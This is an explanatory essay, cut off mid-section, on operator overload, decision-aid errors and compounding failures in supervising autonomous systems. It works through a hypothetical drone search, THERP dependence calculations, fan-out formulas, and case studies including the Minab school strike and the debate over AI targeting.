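# Information overload and compounding operator error in the interfaces of autonomous systems

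## What an operator of an autonomous system does, and the limits on attention

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task for some time without a person steering every step. Examples include search drones, driverless cars, ships under automatic control and software agents. Almost all of them have an operator, a person who supervises the system and can direct, correct or stop it. The operator may be hundreds of kilometres from the machine, and works through a human-machine interface, which consists of the screens, controls and software used to monitor and direct the system.

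Some interfaces show so much that the operator overlooks the one reading that matters. Others show so little of the system's reasons that the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. An explanation is the obvious remedy, but it gives the operator more to read. In both cases, a small slip can become a compounding error, whose consequences grow as later steps accept it and build on it.

In a hypothetical search for a missing boat, one operator at a rescue service supervises four uncrewed aircraft. A decision aid (software that recommends actions for the operator to accept or reject) makes 200 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, an average of one every 2 minutes 24 seconds. It might recommend sending aircraft 2 to the next square of sea, or marking a square as searched. Ten of the recommendations are wrong, and nothing on the screen shows which ones. If the operator wrongly agrees to mark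 the boat's square as searched, later recommendations will send the aircraft elsewhere.

### Supervisory control

The operator's work is supervisory control, which means setting goals for a machine, monitoring it and stepping in when needed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the name to the way people manage staff. A human supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results. In supervisory control, a computer takes the place of the staff. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome. The supervisor makes small adjustments almost immediately while monitoring, but lessons feed back into planning only over a long time.

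In *Automation*, Sheridan counts six functions because he separates diagnosing a problem from intervening. An operator who notices that aircraft 3 has drifted off course can only guess at the correction until they work out whether wind, a faulty sensor or an earlier command caused the drift.

Through the interface, the operator sends the system commands, settings, approvals and overrides, and receives status readings, camera images, alerts, recommendations and requests for approval. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of an operator who enters a target's coordinates and receives the system's own coordinates and its estimate of collateral damage. Drawing on robotics research, she writes that an interface must let the operator observe the system's state, predict its behaviour and influence what it does.

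Sheridan and Hennessy point out that because the operator always sees and acts through the computer, he or she may not know whether it is responding to fresh feedback from the world or only following its instructions. On the search operator's map, for example, a square may turn the same green whether a camera covered it or the aircraft's planned route crossed it.

Sheridan and Hennessy had aircraft, ships, power stations and factory robots in mind. Researchers now study the same job in people who run ships remotely, as in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, and people who watch over driverless cars by video link, as in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*. The job now also includes overseeing software. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human oversight of AI as monitoring and intervening, and they include AI agents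 that act on their own across several steps. They warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

### Awareness, workload and overload

To supervise anything, an operator needs situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, each depending on the one before. Perception is noticing what is happening, such as the fuel reading of aircraft 3 falling faster than the others. Comprehension is understanding what that means, in this case that a headwind is making the aircraft burn more fuel and it cannot finish its square and still get home. Projection is foreseeing what comes next, here that in twenty minutes there will be a gap in the search unless aircraft 4 takes over.

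Most recorded errors in situation awareness are failures to perceive something correctly, which is the lowest level. *Cognitive States Matter*, a paper on car interfaces, cites a figure of about 76% from aviation. The causes it lists include distraction, narrowed attention, high workload and information that was displayed but outside the person's habitual scan. Understanding also affects perception. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, people describing a driving scene noticed details, such as filter lanes, because they had already understood the layout of the road. An operator who misunderstands a situation will presumably also look in the wrong places and miss the evidence that would correct the mistake.

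Workload is how much of an operator's limited attention and time the current tasks take up. Researchers estimate it with questionnaires, among other methods. High workload reduces awareness. *Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology*, a review of research on hospital monitors, notes that people under stress attend less to the edges of the scene, scan less systematically and decide before considering all the available information.

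Information overload is a more specific condition, in which relevant information arrives faster than the operator can find, read and use it. Adding data to the screen can cause it. Suppose that in a busy hour the four aircraft together send a relevant report every 20 seconds, and the operator needs 15 seconds to read and use each one. The operator keeps up, because the reports take only three quarters of the available time. Then suppose the designers add engine readings and weather tables that are irrelevant to the search, and finding each relevant report takes ten seconds longer. The operator can now deal with only 144 of the 180 reports that arrive in the hour. The newest of the 36 left waiting will be 15 minutes old when the operator gets to it, so the operator's picture of the sea will be out of date.

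Cutting data has its own risks. The hospital managers interviewed for *Rural hospital incident command leaders' perceptions of disaster preparedness* complained that official information was scarce early in an incident, and also that emergency services, news outlets and social media overloaded them. Sheridan and Hennessy's rule is to give the supervisor all the information that suits a particular decision, "but no more". The rule is good but hard to follow, because a designer has to guess in advance which decisions will come up. For example, an operator will want the engine readings when an engine fails, even though they are clutter during normal operation.

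### What memory and attention will hold

Working memory, the small store that people use to hold and manipulate information during a task, sets one of the tighter limits. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that George Miller put its capacity at about seven chunks, or units that the mind treats as single items, and that Nelson Cowan later revised the estimate to about four, give or take one. Unless people rehearse the material, it fades in roughly 15 to 20 seconds.

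People can hold more items in mind when the items are grouped. In *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed people sequences of up to twelve items, in sets of one kind (such as three colours, then three shapes), and asked them to recall everything in order. With pauses between the sets, for each item people lost from the first set, they gained more than one from the others, as if they had packed whole sets into single chunks. Without pauses, and with the items of each set scattered through the sequence, they gained only about one item for each one lost. Belonging to the same category helped little unless the items also arrived together.

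For the search operator, the position, heading, fuel and current task of four aircraft make sixteen facts, far more than anyone can hold in working memory separately. The operator might just be able to keep four aircraft in mind if the screen groups each aircraft's facts together, though this is an extrapolation from experiments on memory for coloured shapes. Operators can also look back at the screen, so the limit should matter most when an alert covers the display or they have to switch pages.

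Psychologists still disagree about the nature of the limit on working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two accounts. In the first, memory has a fixed number of slots and drops whatever does not fit, so an overloaded operator would forget an aircraft. In the second, all items share one resource and each extra item makes the rest less precise, so the operator would remember roughly where the aircraft was.

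People also divide their attention badly. In an experiment reported in *Is multitasking efficient?* (Jung, Janczyk and colleagues, 2026), eighteen people judged whether a tone was high or low and then whether a digit was odd or even. They took 826 milliseconds to answer the digit when it followed the tone by half a second, and 1,180 milliseconds when it followed by a twentieth of a second. The standard explanation, known as a bottleneck, is that people can see one thing while pressing a button for another but choose responses one at a time, so the second choice has to wait. A rival explanation is that people make both choices at once, but with a limited capacity that the two must share. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) analysed brain recordings made during a similar task and found that the steps of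 the two tasks interleaved differently from trial to trial and from person to person, which fits poorly with a fixed queue. Earlier studies that they review found that practice shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

Jung and colleagues also found that doing two tasks at once can be faster overall, even though the second answer comes late. People finished both tasks in 1,230 milliseconds when they overlapped, against 1,516 when the digit appeared only after the answer to the tone. Total errors did not differ significantly (4.9% with the closest overlap, 3.1% in sequence), but with only eighteen participants this is weak evidence that accuracy was unaffected. If an operator's second task is to respond to an alert, the delay in that response matters more than the total time. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* puts the delay from even a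 simple response at half a second or more, which at 30 miles an hour adds about seven metres to a car's braking distance. Half a second hardly matters in a search that lasts all day, but the finding that even very easy decisions interfere with each other still applies.

Attention is also a problem during quiet hours. Puscas writes that people cannot hold their attention steady on a system that seldom needs them, and that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it fails. An operator whose aid is right 95% of the time gets used to agreeing with it.

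### Slips, lapses and mistakes

These limits lead to different kinds of error, which need different remedies. The usual division, from the psychologist James Reason, is into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the operator intends the right action but carries it out wrongly, such as by clicking on aircraft 3 when they meant to redirect aircraft 2. In a lapse, the operator forgets to do something, as when they plan to recheck a foggy square, take a radio call and never go back to it. In a mistake, the operator correctly carries out a wrong plan, such as sending all four aircraft north because they wrongly believe the boat drifted that way.

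A confirmation prompt such as "Redirect aircraft 3?" may help the operator catch the slip, and a reminder may help them catch the lapse. Neither helps with the mistake, because the operator intends what the screen describes and will confirm it. Only information that changes the operator's understanding can help, but an overloaded operator has little attention left to take it in.

### Telling right advice from wrong

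Accepting a wrong recommendation can be any of the three, so researchers who study decision aids usually score the outcome rather than the cause. They borrow their terms from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Accepting a right recommendation is a hit, and rejecting it is a miss. Accepting a wrong recommendation is a false alarm, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), volunteers chose between uncrewed vehicles on the advice of an imperfect aid. Besides these terms, the paper uses "misuse" for accepting incorrect advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

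Here are three imaginary operators on the same shift of 190 right recommendations and ten wrong ones.

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Decisions right | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 190 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 95% | 0 | undefined |
| Checks, and rejects readily | 182 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 95% | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Checks, but leans towards yes | 189 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 97% | 2.6 | −1.3 |

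Sensitivity is how well an operator tells right advice from wrong. Bias is how far the operator leans towards agreeing whatever the advice. Both come from two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong ones that the operator accepts. The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Then

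d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the operator in the middle row, H is 182/190, or 0.958, and F is 2/10, so d′ = 1.73 + 0.84 = 2.57 and c = −½ (1.73 − 0.84) = −0.44. The negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting advice. The formulas don't work for the operator who accepts everything, because z of 100% is infinite, but someone who treats right and wrong advice identically has no sensitivity.

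The percentage of correct decisions hides nearly all of this. An operator who never reads the recommendations scores 95%, the same as one who catches eight of the ten errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) criticizes much research on AI advice for this reason. Such research measures accuracy and agreement, which cannot show whether a design has changed how much evidence people need before they say yes. In the paper's experiments, expertise in the subject did not protect people from this change.

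The operator in the bottom row has the best score, but whether they are the best of the three depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on how people fail to see things while attending elsewhere, describes the threshold for saying yes as one that people can move to suit the payoffs. With 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, leaning towards yes is sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best value of c in theory is about −1.15 for someone with this sensitivity, which is close to the bottom row's value. The middle row's −0.44 is best when a false alarm is about six times as bad as a miss. In a search, a false alarm seems more than six times as bad, because it may lead to abandoning the boat, while a miss wastes a few minutes of flying.

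Ten wrong recommendations are also a very small sample for judging an operator. One who rejects eight of the ten might, over a long career, reject anywhere from just under half to nearly all wrong recommendations. *Interacting with fallible AI* handles the same imbalance with a statistical model that reports how uncertain each estimate is, and a score from a single shift deserves the same caution.

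Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, is narrower than the bias in the table. Tatasciore and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the aid as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An operator may lean towards yes for good reasons, having checked and found little wrong. An operator shows automation bias when the camera picture shows fog over the square and they still mark the square as searched because the aid proposed doing so. The experiments on automation bias are mostly useful for deciding where to place checks.

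Designers' main answer to this problem is transparency, meaning how far the interface shows what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Researchers grade transparency in levels. Puscas separates this real-time transparency from explainability, which accounts for what the machine did afterwards. If a map shows fog over a square that the aid proposes to mark as searched, the operator has a chance to refuse. A report the next morning on why the aid ignored the fog comes too late to change that decision, though it can teach the operator when to distrust the aid. Transparency and explainability overlap when a recommendation arrives with its reasons attached. For the operator, the practical difference is whether the reasons arrive early enough to read before deciding.

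### Overload and explanation in the debate on weapons

The problems of too much information and too little explanation came together in the debate over autonomous weapons. A United Nations group of governmental experts has formally discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017. Most of its members agree that people must keep some control over these weapons, but they have had more trouble agreeing on what that control consists of. A report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020) and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits on the weapon itself, limits on where it operates, and human supervision while it is in use. Operators supervise the weapon through an interface, and delegates began to call for interfaces that operators could readily understand.

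Puscas wrote her report for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, partly to show how much that phrase assumes. A screen and a stop button give an operator control only if the operator can make sense of the screen in time. Supervisors face data overload, long stretches in which nothing happens, and systems whose behaviour they do not understand. Machine learning makes systems even harder to understand, because one that keeps learning can come to behave differently from the one its operator trained on. Puscas is sceptical of the obvious remedy, which is to have the interface explain more. Explanations can give operators too much detail, reinforce a wrong idea of how the system works, or convince operators who should have checked. In combat, where there is little time to read them, explanations can add to the workload they were meant to reduce.

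Simplifying the display does not resolve the conflict either. Many of the engineers she cites hold that a cleaner screen only hides a system's complexity from the person responsible for it. Her report is a review of other people's research, supported by interviews with eight experts, so it establishes that the conflict exists but does not measure its size or identify the right balance.

Some designers have proposed building trust by showing the operator the probability that a target is legitimate, such as 87%. Puscas asks whether 87% is enough to attack, what the other 13% consists of, and whether the screen should show "13% uncertain" instead. Such a figure would not help the search operator either. The aid could accurately print "95%" beside each of its 200 recommendations, and the operator would still not know which ten to reject.

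## Tracing how a small error grows into an accident

When the search operator wrongly agrees to mark the boat's square as searched, the mistake does no immediate harm. The boat is still afloat, the aircraft still have fuel, and anyone who notices the mistake can undo it with a click. The harm comes hours later, after other people and software have treated the square as searched. To find out whether an interface is safe, a designer has to trace the error through those hours.

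### Following one error forward

The designer lists the steps from the first input to the final effect and asks, for each one, who could notice the error, what evidence they would have, and how much time they would have to notice it. Suppose fog covered the square when aircraft 2 crossed it.

| Step | Who could notice | Evidence in front of them | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 2 crosses the square in fog | Operator | A grey camera picture | A minute or two, with three other aircraft to watch |
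| The aid recommends marking the square as searched | Operator | The same picture, if it is still on the screen | About 2 minutes 24 seconds, until the next recommendation |
| The square turns green on the map | Operator on the next shift | A green square like all the others | Hours |
| The aid sends the aircraft further out | Operator on the next shift | A flight plan that fits the map | Hours |
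| The coordinator calls off the search | Coordinator | A map with no gaps | As long as the coordinator likes |

Further down the table, people have more time to catch the error but less evidence of it. The only person who can see the fog has about two minutes to act on it. The coordinator has all afternoon, but by then nothing on the coordinator's screen shows that there was fog, so even a careful coordinator could check the map repeatedly and find nothing wrong. Each later step is also reasonable given the one before, since it makes sense to send aircraft away from a square that somebody has searched.

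The table suggests two possible repairs. The designer can give the operator more time at the second step, or can keep the evidence visible at later steps, for example by hatching every map square that an aircraft crossed in poor visibility. Hatching probably takes fewer resources, and it gives two more people a chance to catch the error. Asking a third person to approve the plain green map would achieve almost nothing.

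Engineers have formal versions of this exercise. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from each thing that could go wrong and works forward, while fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back. Accident investigators usually work backwards from an accident that has already happened, and hindsight makes the path to it look more obvious than it was to the people involved. Working forward avoids this bias but leaves the designer with hundreds of possible errors, most of them harmless. One way to shorten the list is to find the steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing a weapon or calling off a search, and ask what the person involved can see just before each one.

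### Latent errors and layered defences

The fog error caused harm within a day, but other errors can take years to do so. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason separated active errors, whose effects appear almost at once, from latent errors, which lie unnoticed in a system until something else triggers them. Operators usually make the active errors, while designers, managers and maintenance staff make most of the latent ones. The latent error in the search is the rule that turns a square green whenever a planned route crosses it. A programmer wrote the rule long before the shift, and it does no harm in clear weather.

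Reason pictured an organization's defences as slices of Swiss cheese standing in a row. Each slice has holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let an error through every slice. This model shifted many investigators' attention from the last person to touch the system, who has often inherited other people's errors, to the layers that should have caught the problem.

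The main weakness of the Swiss cheese model is that it does not explain what the holes are or why they line up. A reader who takes the slices literally will assume that each one fails separately and that adding a slice always helps. In the search, though, the next operator and the coordinator both rely on the same map, so one hole runs through both slices. Critics such as the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker also object that the model is static, whereas people at work keep adapting to one another. Latent errors are a further problem, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find some in any organization, including those that never have an accident.

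### Tight coupling

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will have accidents sooner or later, however well people run it. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that the operators neither expect nor see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so people cannot pause the process while they work out what is wrong. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding complexity.

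Coupling largely determines what goes in the table's last column. The search is loosely coupled because aircraft can circle and squares can be searched later. The crews of the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had far less time, as did the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

The main criticism of Perrow is that nobody can measure his two properties, complexity and tight coupling. Without a scale, it is easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled once it has failed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins made this criticism in 1999 and added that most major accidents have more ordinary causes, such as managers who ignore warnings. Other researchers pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which look complex and tightly coupled but have had few accidents. Perrow's defenders answer that a few decades with few accidents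 cannot refute a claim about rare events. That is true, but it also makes the claim hard to test. Designers can still use the idea of coupling if they measure it as the time between the first sign of an error and the point at which nobody can undo its effect.

### The chance that every check fails

Some designers go further and put numbers on the trace. The chance of harm is the chance of the error times the chance that each check misses it:

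P(harm) = P(error) × P(check 1 fails) × P(check 2 fails, given that check 1 failed) × P(check 3 fails, given that checks 1 and 2 failed)

Suppose the rescue service's staff mistype a boat's last known position once in every 1,000 entries. Three colleagues check each entry, and each, working alone, misses 10% of errors. If the checks are independent, the chance that an entry is wrong and all three colleagues miss the error is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a million.

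Real checks are rarely independent. The errors that get past the first colleague tend to be the ones that are hard to see, such as two swapped digits that still give a plausible position. The second colleague may also look less carefully, knowing that somebody has already checked. The dependence between two checks is the degree to which the failure of the first makes the second more likely to fail.

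The best-known way to estimate dependence is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It comes from human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that tries to predict how often people get tasks wrong. An analyst considers factors such as how close together two tasks are in time and place and whether the same people do them, then assigns one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails given that the first did, where p is the failure rate of the second task on its own.

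| Dependence | Chance that the next check fails too | When p is 0.1 | Errors that pass all three checks, per million entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 2.1 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.229 | 5.2 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 30 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The three middle formulas are weighted averages. Under high dependence, it is as if the second colleague copied the first colleague's answer half the time, at random, and checked properly the rest of the time. Copying repeats the first colleague's error, while a proper check fails at its usual rate of 10%, so the second check's overall failure probability is (1 + 0.1)/2, or 0.55. Under low dependence, the second colleague copies one time in twenty.

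For three highly dependent checks, the calculation is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 in a million. The first check keeps its ordinary 10% failure rate because no check has failed before it. That rate is optimistic if the person who typed the position also does the first check. If that check is also highly dependent on the original error, the figure rises to 166 in a million.

The formulas also help with deciding where to spend money. Suppose excellent training cuts each colleague's misses from 10% to 1%. The service becomes a thousand times safer if the checks are independent, but only about twelve times safer if they are highly dependent, and almost all of that smaller gain comes from the first check. Hiring a fourth highly dependent checker removes less than half of the remaining risk. Lowering the dependence from high to low makes the service about fourteen times safer with no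 extra training or staff. One way to do this might be to have each colleague work from the original radio message without seeing what the others decided.

### What volume does

The expected number of accidents is the chance per decision times the number of decisions. The rescue service makes 200 entries a shift, three shifts a day, or 219,000 entries a year. It should expect a wrong position to get through about once every four and a half years if the checks are independent, and between six and seven times a year if they are highly dependent.

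Now suppose that better software lets the service handle twice as many entries with the same staff. If the checks stayed as good as before, the number of accidents would double. But each colleague now has half as long for each entry. If they start to miss 20% of errors instead of 10%, then even with independent checks the chance of an accident rises eightfold per entry and sixteenfold over the year, to three or four accidents. With highly dependent checks, the yearly increase is smaller, a little under fivefold, but the total is more than thirty accidents. A system that speeds up decisions therefore adds risk both by increasing the number of entries and by leaving less time to check each one, unless it also makes the checks better.

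There is good reason to distrust numbers like these. Many of the error rates in the THERP handbook came from expert judgement about work in the nuclear plants of the time, and they may not suit someone supervising drones. Swain and Guttmann chose the fractions in their formulas as convenient steps between no dependence and complete dependence, rather than deriving them from experiments. The analyst then picks a level of dependence by judgement, and in the example that choice alone can change the answer a hundredfold. When a European research centre gave the same tasks to several teams of analysts in the 1980s, their estimates differed by more than a factor of ten.

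A deeper objection is that the method treats an error as a random failure at a known step. But an operator who misunderstands the situation is acting sensibly given what they believe, and will probably repeat the error whenever the situation recurs. The method also assigns no probability to errors that nobody thought to list.

These objections defeat any claim that a system will kill exactly one person in a million uses, but they weaken comparisons between designs less. For example, we don't need data about nuclear plants to conclude that if a second checker copies the first checker's answer half the time, the second check can remove at most half of the errors that reach it, however skilled the checker is.

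### A battery change in Afghanistan

On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar, an American B-52 bomber dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the soldiers who had called for it, killing three Americans and at least five of their Afghan allies. In March 2002 the *Washington Post* published an explanation from an unnamed senior defence official.

By that account, an air controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. A few minutes earlier, the controller had given them to a fighter aircraft in degrees, minutes and seconds. The bomber's crew needed them in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated the position again. Then the receiver's battery died. When the receiver restarted with a new battery, it displayed its own position. Unaware that it would do this, the controller read those coordinates to the bomber's crew.

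This is a mode error, meaning an action that is right in one state of a system but done in another. Reading out the numbers on the screen was correct while the receiver showed the target's position but disastrous once it showed the user's own. The designers' choice to show the user's position at startup was a latent error, though an understandable one, since most people who switch on a GPS receiver want to know where they are.

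The controller had better evidence than anyone else, the coordinates given to the fighter, but they were in the other format. With invented numbers, someone who has written down 31° 52′ 30″ must divide 52.5 by 60 to see that it matches 31.875°, and this controller would have had to do a similar conversion with a bomber approaching. Having the crew read the coordinates back would not have helped, because a read-back tests only whether the crew heard correctly. In THERP's terms, it depends completely on the controller being right. The crew might have caught the error by comparing the coordinates with a map of friendly positions, if it had one available. After the release, no check could help, and the bomb's accuracy made it more dangerous to the people on the ground.

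Better training could teach controllers about this receiver, but a change to the display would protect even people who had never heard of the problem. The receiver could start with an empty target field after losing power, or label the coordinates "your position" in large letters.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

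Independently of any official inquiry, Amnesty International found that guided weapons hit the school building directly, along with 12 structures in a neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school was once inside that compound. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that Amnesty's satellite images show a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the naval base beside the school.

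The evidence that American forces fired the missiles is nearly as strong. According to two unnamed officials in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), a preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion within two weeks. Publicly, President Trump first blamed Iran, and by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, as Airwars notes.

A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own findings in September. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its conclusion that the United States deliberately targeted the school building, which rules out a missile that strayed from the base. The mission found that American forces had not properly verified what the building was and described this failure as "beyond mere negligence". It saw reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal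 court would apply. According to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), the mission also found that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity.

If the mission is right, the strike was a mistake in Reason's sense and not a slip, because the missiles went where the planners sent them, but the planners were wrong about what was there. A confirmation prompt would therefore not have stopped the strike.

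### How the wrong target may have survived

Why the school was a target is less certain, because the accounts come mostly from unnamed people describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not published by mid-October. Most of them blame outdated intelligence, and the UN mission reported that credible civil society organizations did too. In *Washington Post* reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said that the building was an approved target and that somebody had identified it as a factory. A second person knew of an arms depot on the target list in the same area, but did not know whether planners had confused the two.

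According to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the *Los Angeles Times* and Bloomberg, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike. The people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note, in part because the military's systems were not connected. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both the old target database and its delayed replacement, did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them.

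If this is right, one of the checks worked, because someone noticed the error from good evidence and with years to spare. But the correction never reached the people who relied on the old entry. Anyone tracing an error should therefore also check, at every step, where a correction goes. In the search, an operator's note of "fog" in a shift log does little good if the coordinator never opens the log.

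Later reviewers may have had no such evidence. Public information showed a school at the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. It is unclear whether anyone asked for such a comparison. If several people approved the target and all of them relied on the same old entry, their approvals were almost entirely dependent on one another. *The Decoder* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, which would at least draw on different data, and pass anomalies to a person.

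Some reports also describe cuts to the Pentagon staff who work on preventing civilian harm. The cuts could have removed a check, but nobody has shown publicly that those staff would have reviewed this target.

An unnamed official told KEYT, a local news outlet, that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, much like those in Reason's book. Investigators had sent their findings in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. In October, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after November's elections. Even a published report might leave questions open. An article in Just Security draws on a study of more than 200 American military investigations into civilian harm, which found numerous shortcomings in how the military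 conducts them.

### The dispute over AI's part

The American campaign relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff plan strikes. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). According to Foreign Policy In Focus, it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It is not publicly known whether the system recommended the school as a target.

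*Semafor*'s sources blame people, not AI. Officials who spoke to The New York Times likewise described a common human error of wartime. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed ten civilians in 2021. On this view, blaming the software excuses the institution that failed to keep its intelligence up to date.

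Others worry more about speed. *Semafor* reports that Maven condenses hours or days of planning into minutes. Bloomberg reported in September that the school was one of about 1,000 targets struck on the first day, in a barrage that Maven made possible. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats that figure and says that Palantir has since upgraded the system to re-examine its underlying intelligence. Also in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

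*Semafor*'s sources may well be right that people, not an algorithm, put the wrong entry in the database and left it there, but the pace of the campaign could still have weakened the checks that might have caught it. To judge that, the public would need to know how long reviewers spent on this target and what information they had, and neither has been made public. A slower campaign might have hit the same school, because even reviewers with a whole day would have needed a reason to look at newer images or a rule requiring it.

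If the invented figure of one in a million applied to each target, the chance of at least one such accident among 1,000 targets would be one in a thousand. At 30 in a million, it would be about 3%. The accident happened on the first day, which is some reason to doubt that the checks were both good and independent. This is weak evidence, though, because one accident in 1,000 targets is statistically compatible with true rates from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, and people are examining that day because something went terribly wrong.

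### A false report about a ship

CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that, during the same war, the American military had been preparing to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because it believed the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Keating recounts that this belief came from an "entirely false" intelligence report by an analyst who had used AI and misidentified the cargo. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had almost started a war.

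The report led to a plan, the plan put aircraft in the air, and the next step would have put armed sailors on the deck of a Chinese ship. Until that last step, the commanders could still call the operation off. Knowing who noticed the error, and from what evidence, would be very useful because it would identify a check that worked when others had failed. CNN's story does not explain this, or exactly how the analyst used AI.

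Nothing reported so far shows that the analyst had any evidence against what the AI produced, so Keating may be too quick to call the incident an apparent textbook case of automation bias. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford, gave Keating a simpler explanation. She said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to pass on how uncertain their sources were, and that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from. If the report stated the cargo as fact, the officers planning the boarding were in much the same position as the coordinator with the green map.

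## Deciding how many tasks, and which, one operator can hold

The search operator had about two minutes to notice the fog because three other aircraft also needed attention. With only one aircraft, the operator might have studied the picture longer, but the service would have needed three more operators. Anyone who staffs a control room has to decide how many vehicles to give each person, and what other work that person can do at the same time.

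### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run at once. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood describe the robots as giving leverage to the user's attention. Estimates of fan-out depend on neglect time, which is how long a robot performs acceptably with nobody attending to it, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard.

Suppose a search aircraft flies well for 150 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of attention. A full cycle lasts 180 seconds and takes 30 seconds of the operator's time, so the operator can fit in 180/30, or six, aircraft. In general,

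fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The "plus one" is the aircraft that the operator is attending to while the other five fly alone.

Six aircraft are possible only if they ask for help in perfect rotation and the operator never pauses. In practice, two aircraft sometimes need help together and one has to wait. An aircraft may also need help without the operator noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time to the divisor:

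fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the answer falls from six to 150/50 + 1, or four.

The formula counts waiting time against the operator's capacity, even though an aircraft in a queue takes up none of the operator's time, because a waiting aircraft is already performing below standard when it should be getting help. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles one person can control. The formula is also somewhat circular, because the waiting time depends on the number of aircraft, which the designer is trying to find.

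### Why delays climb

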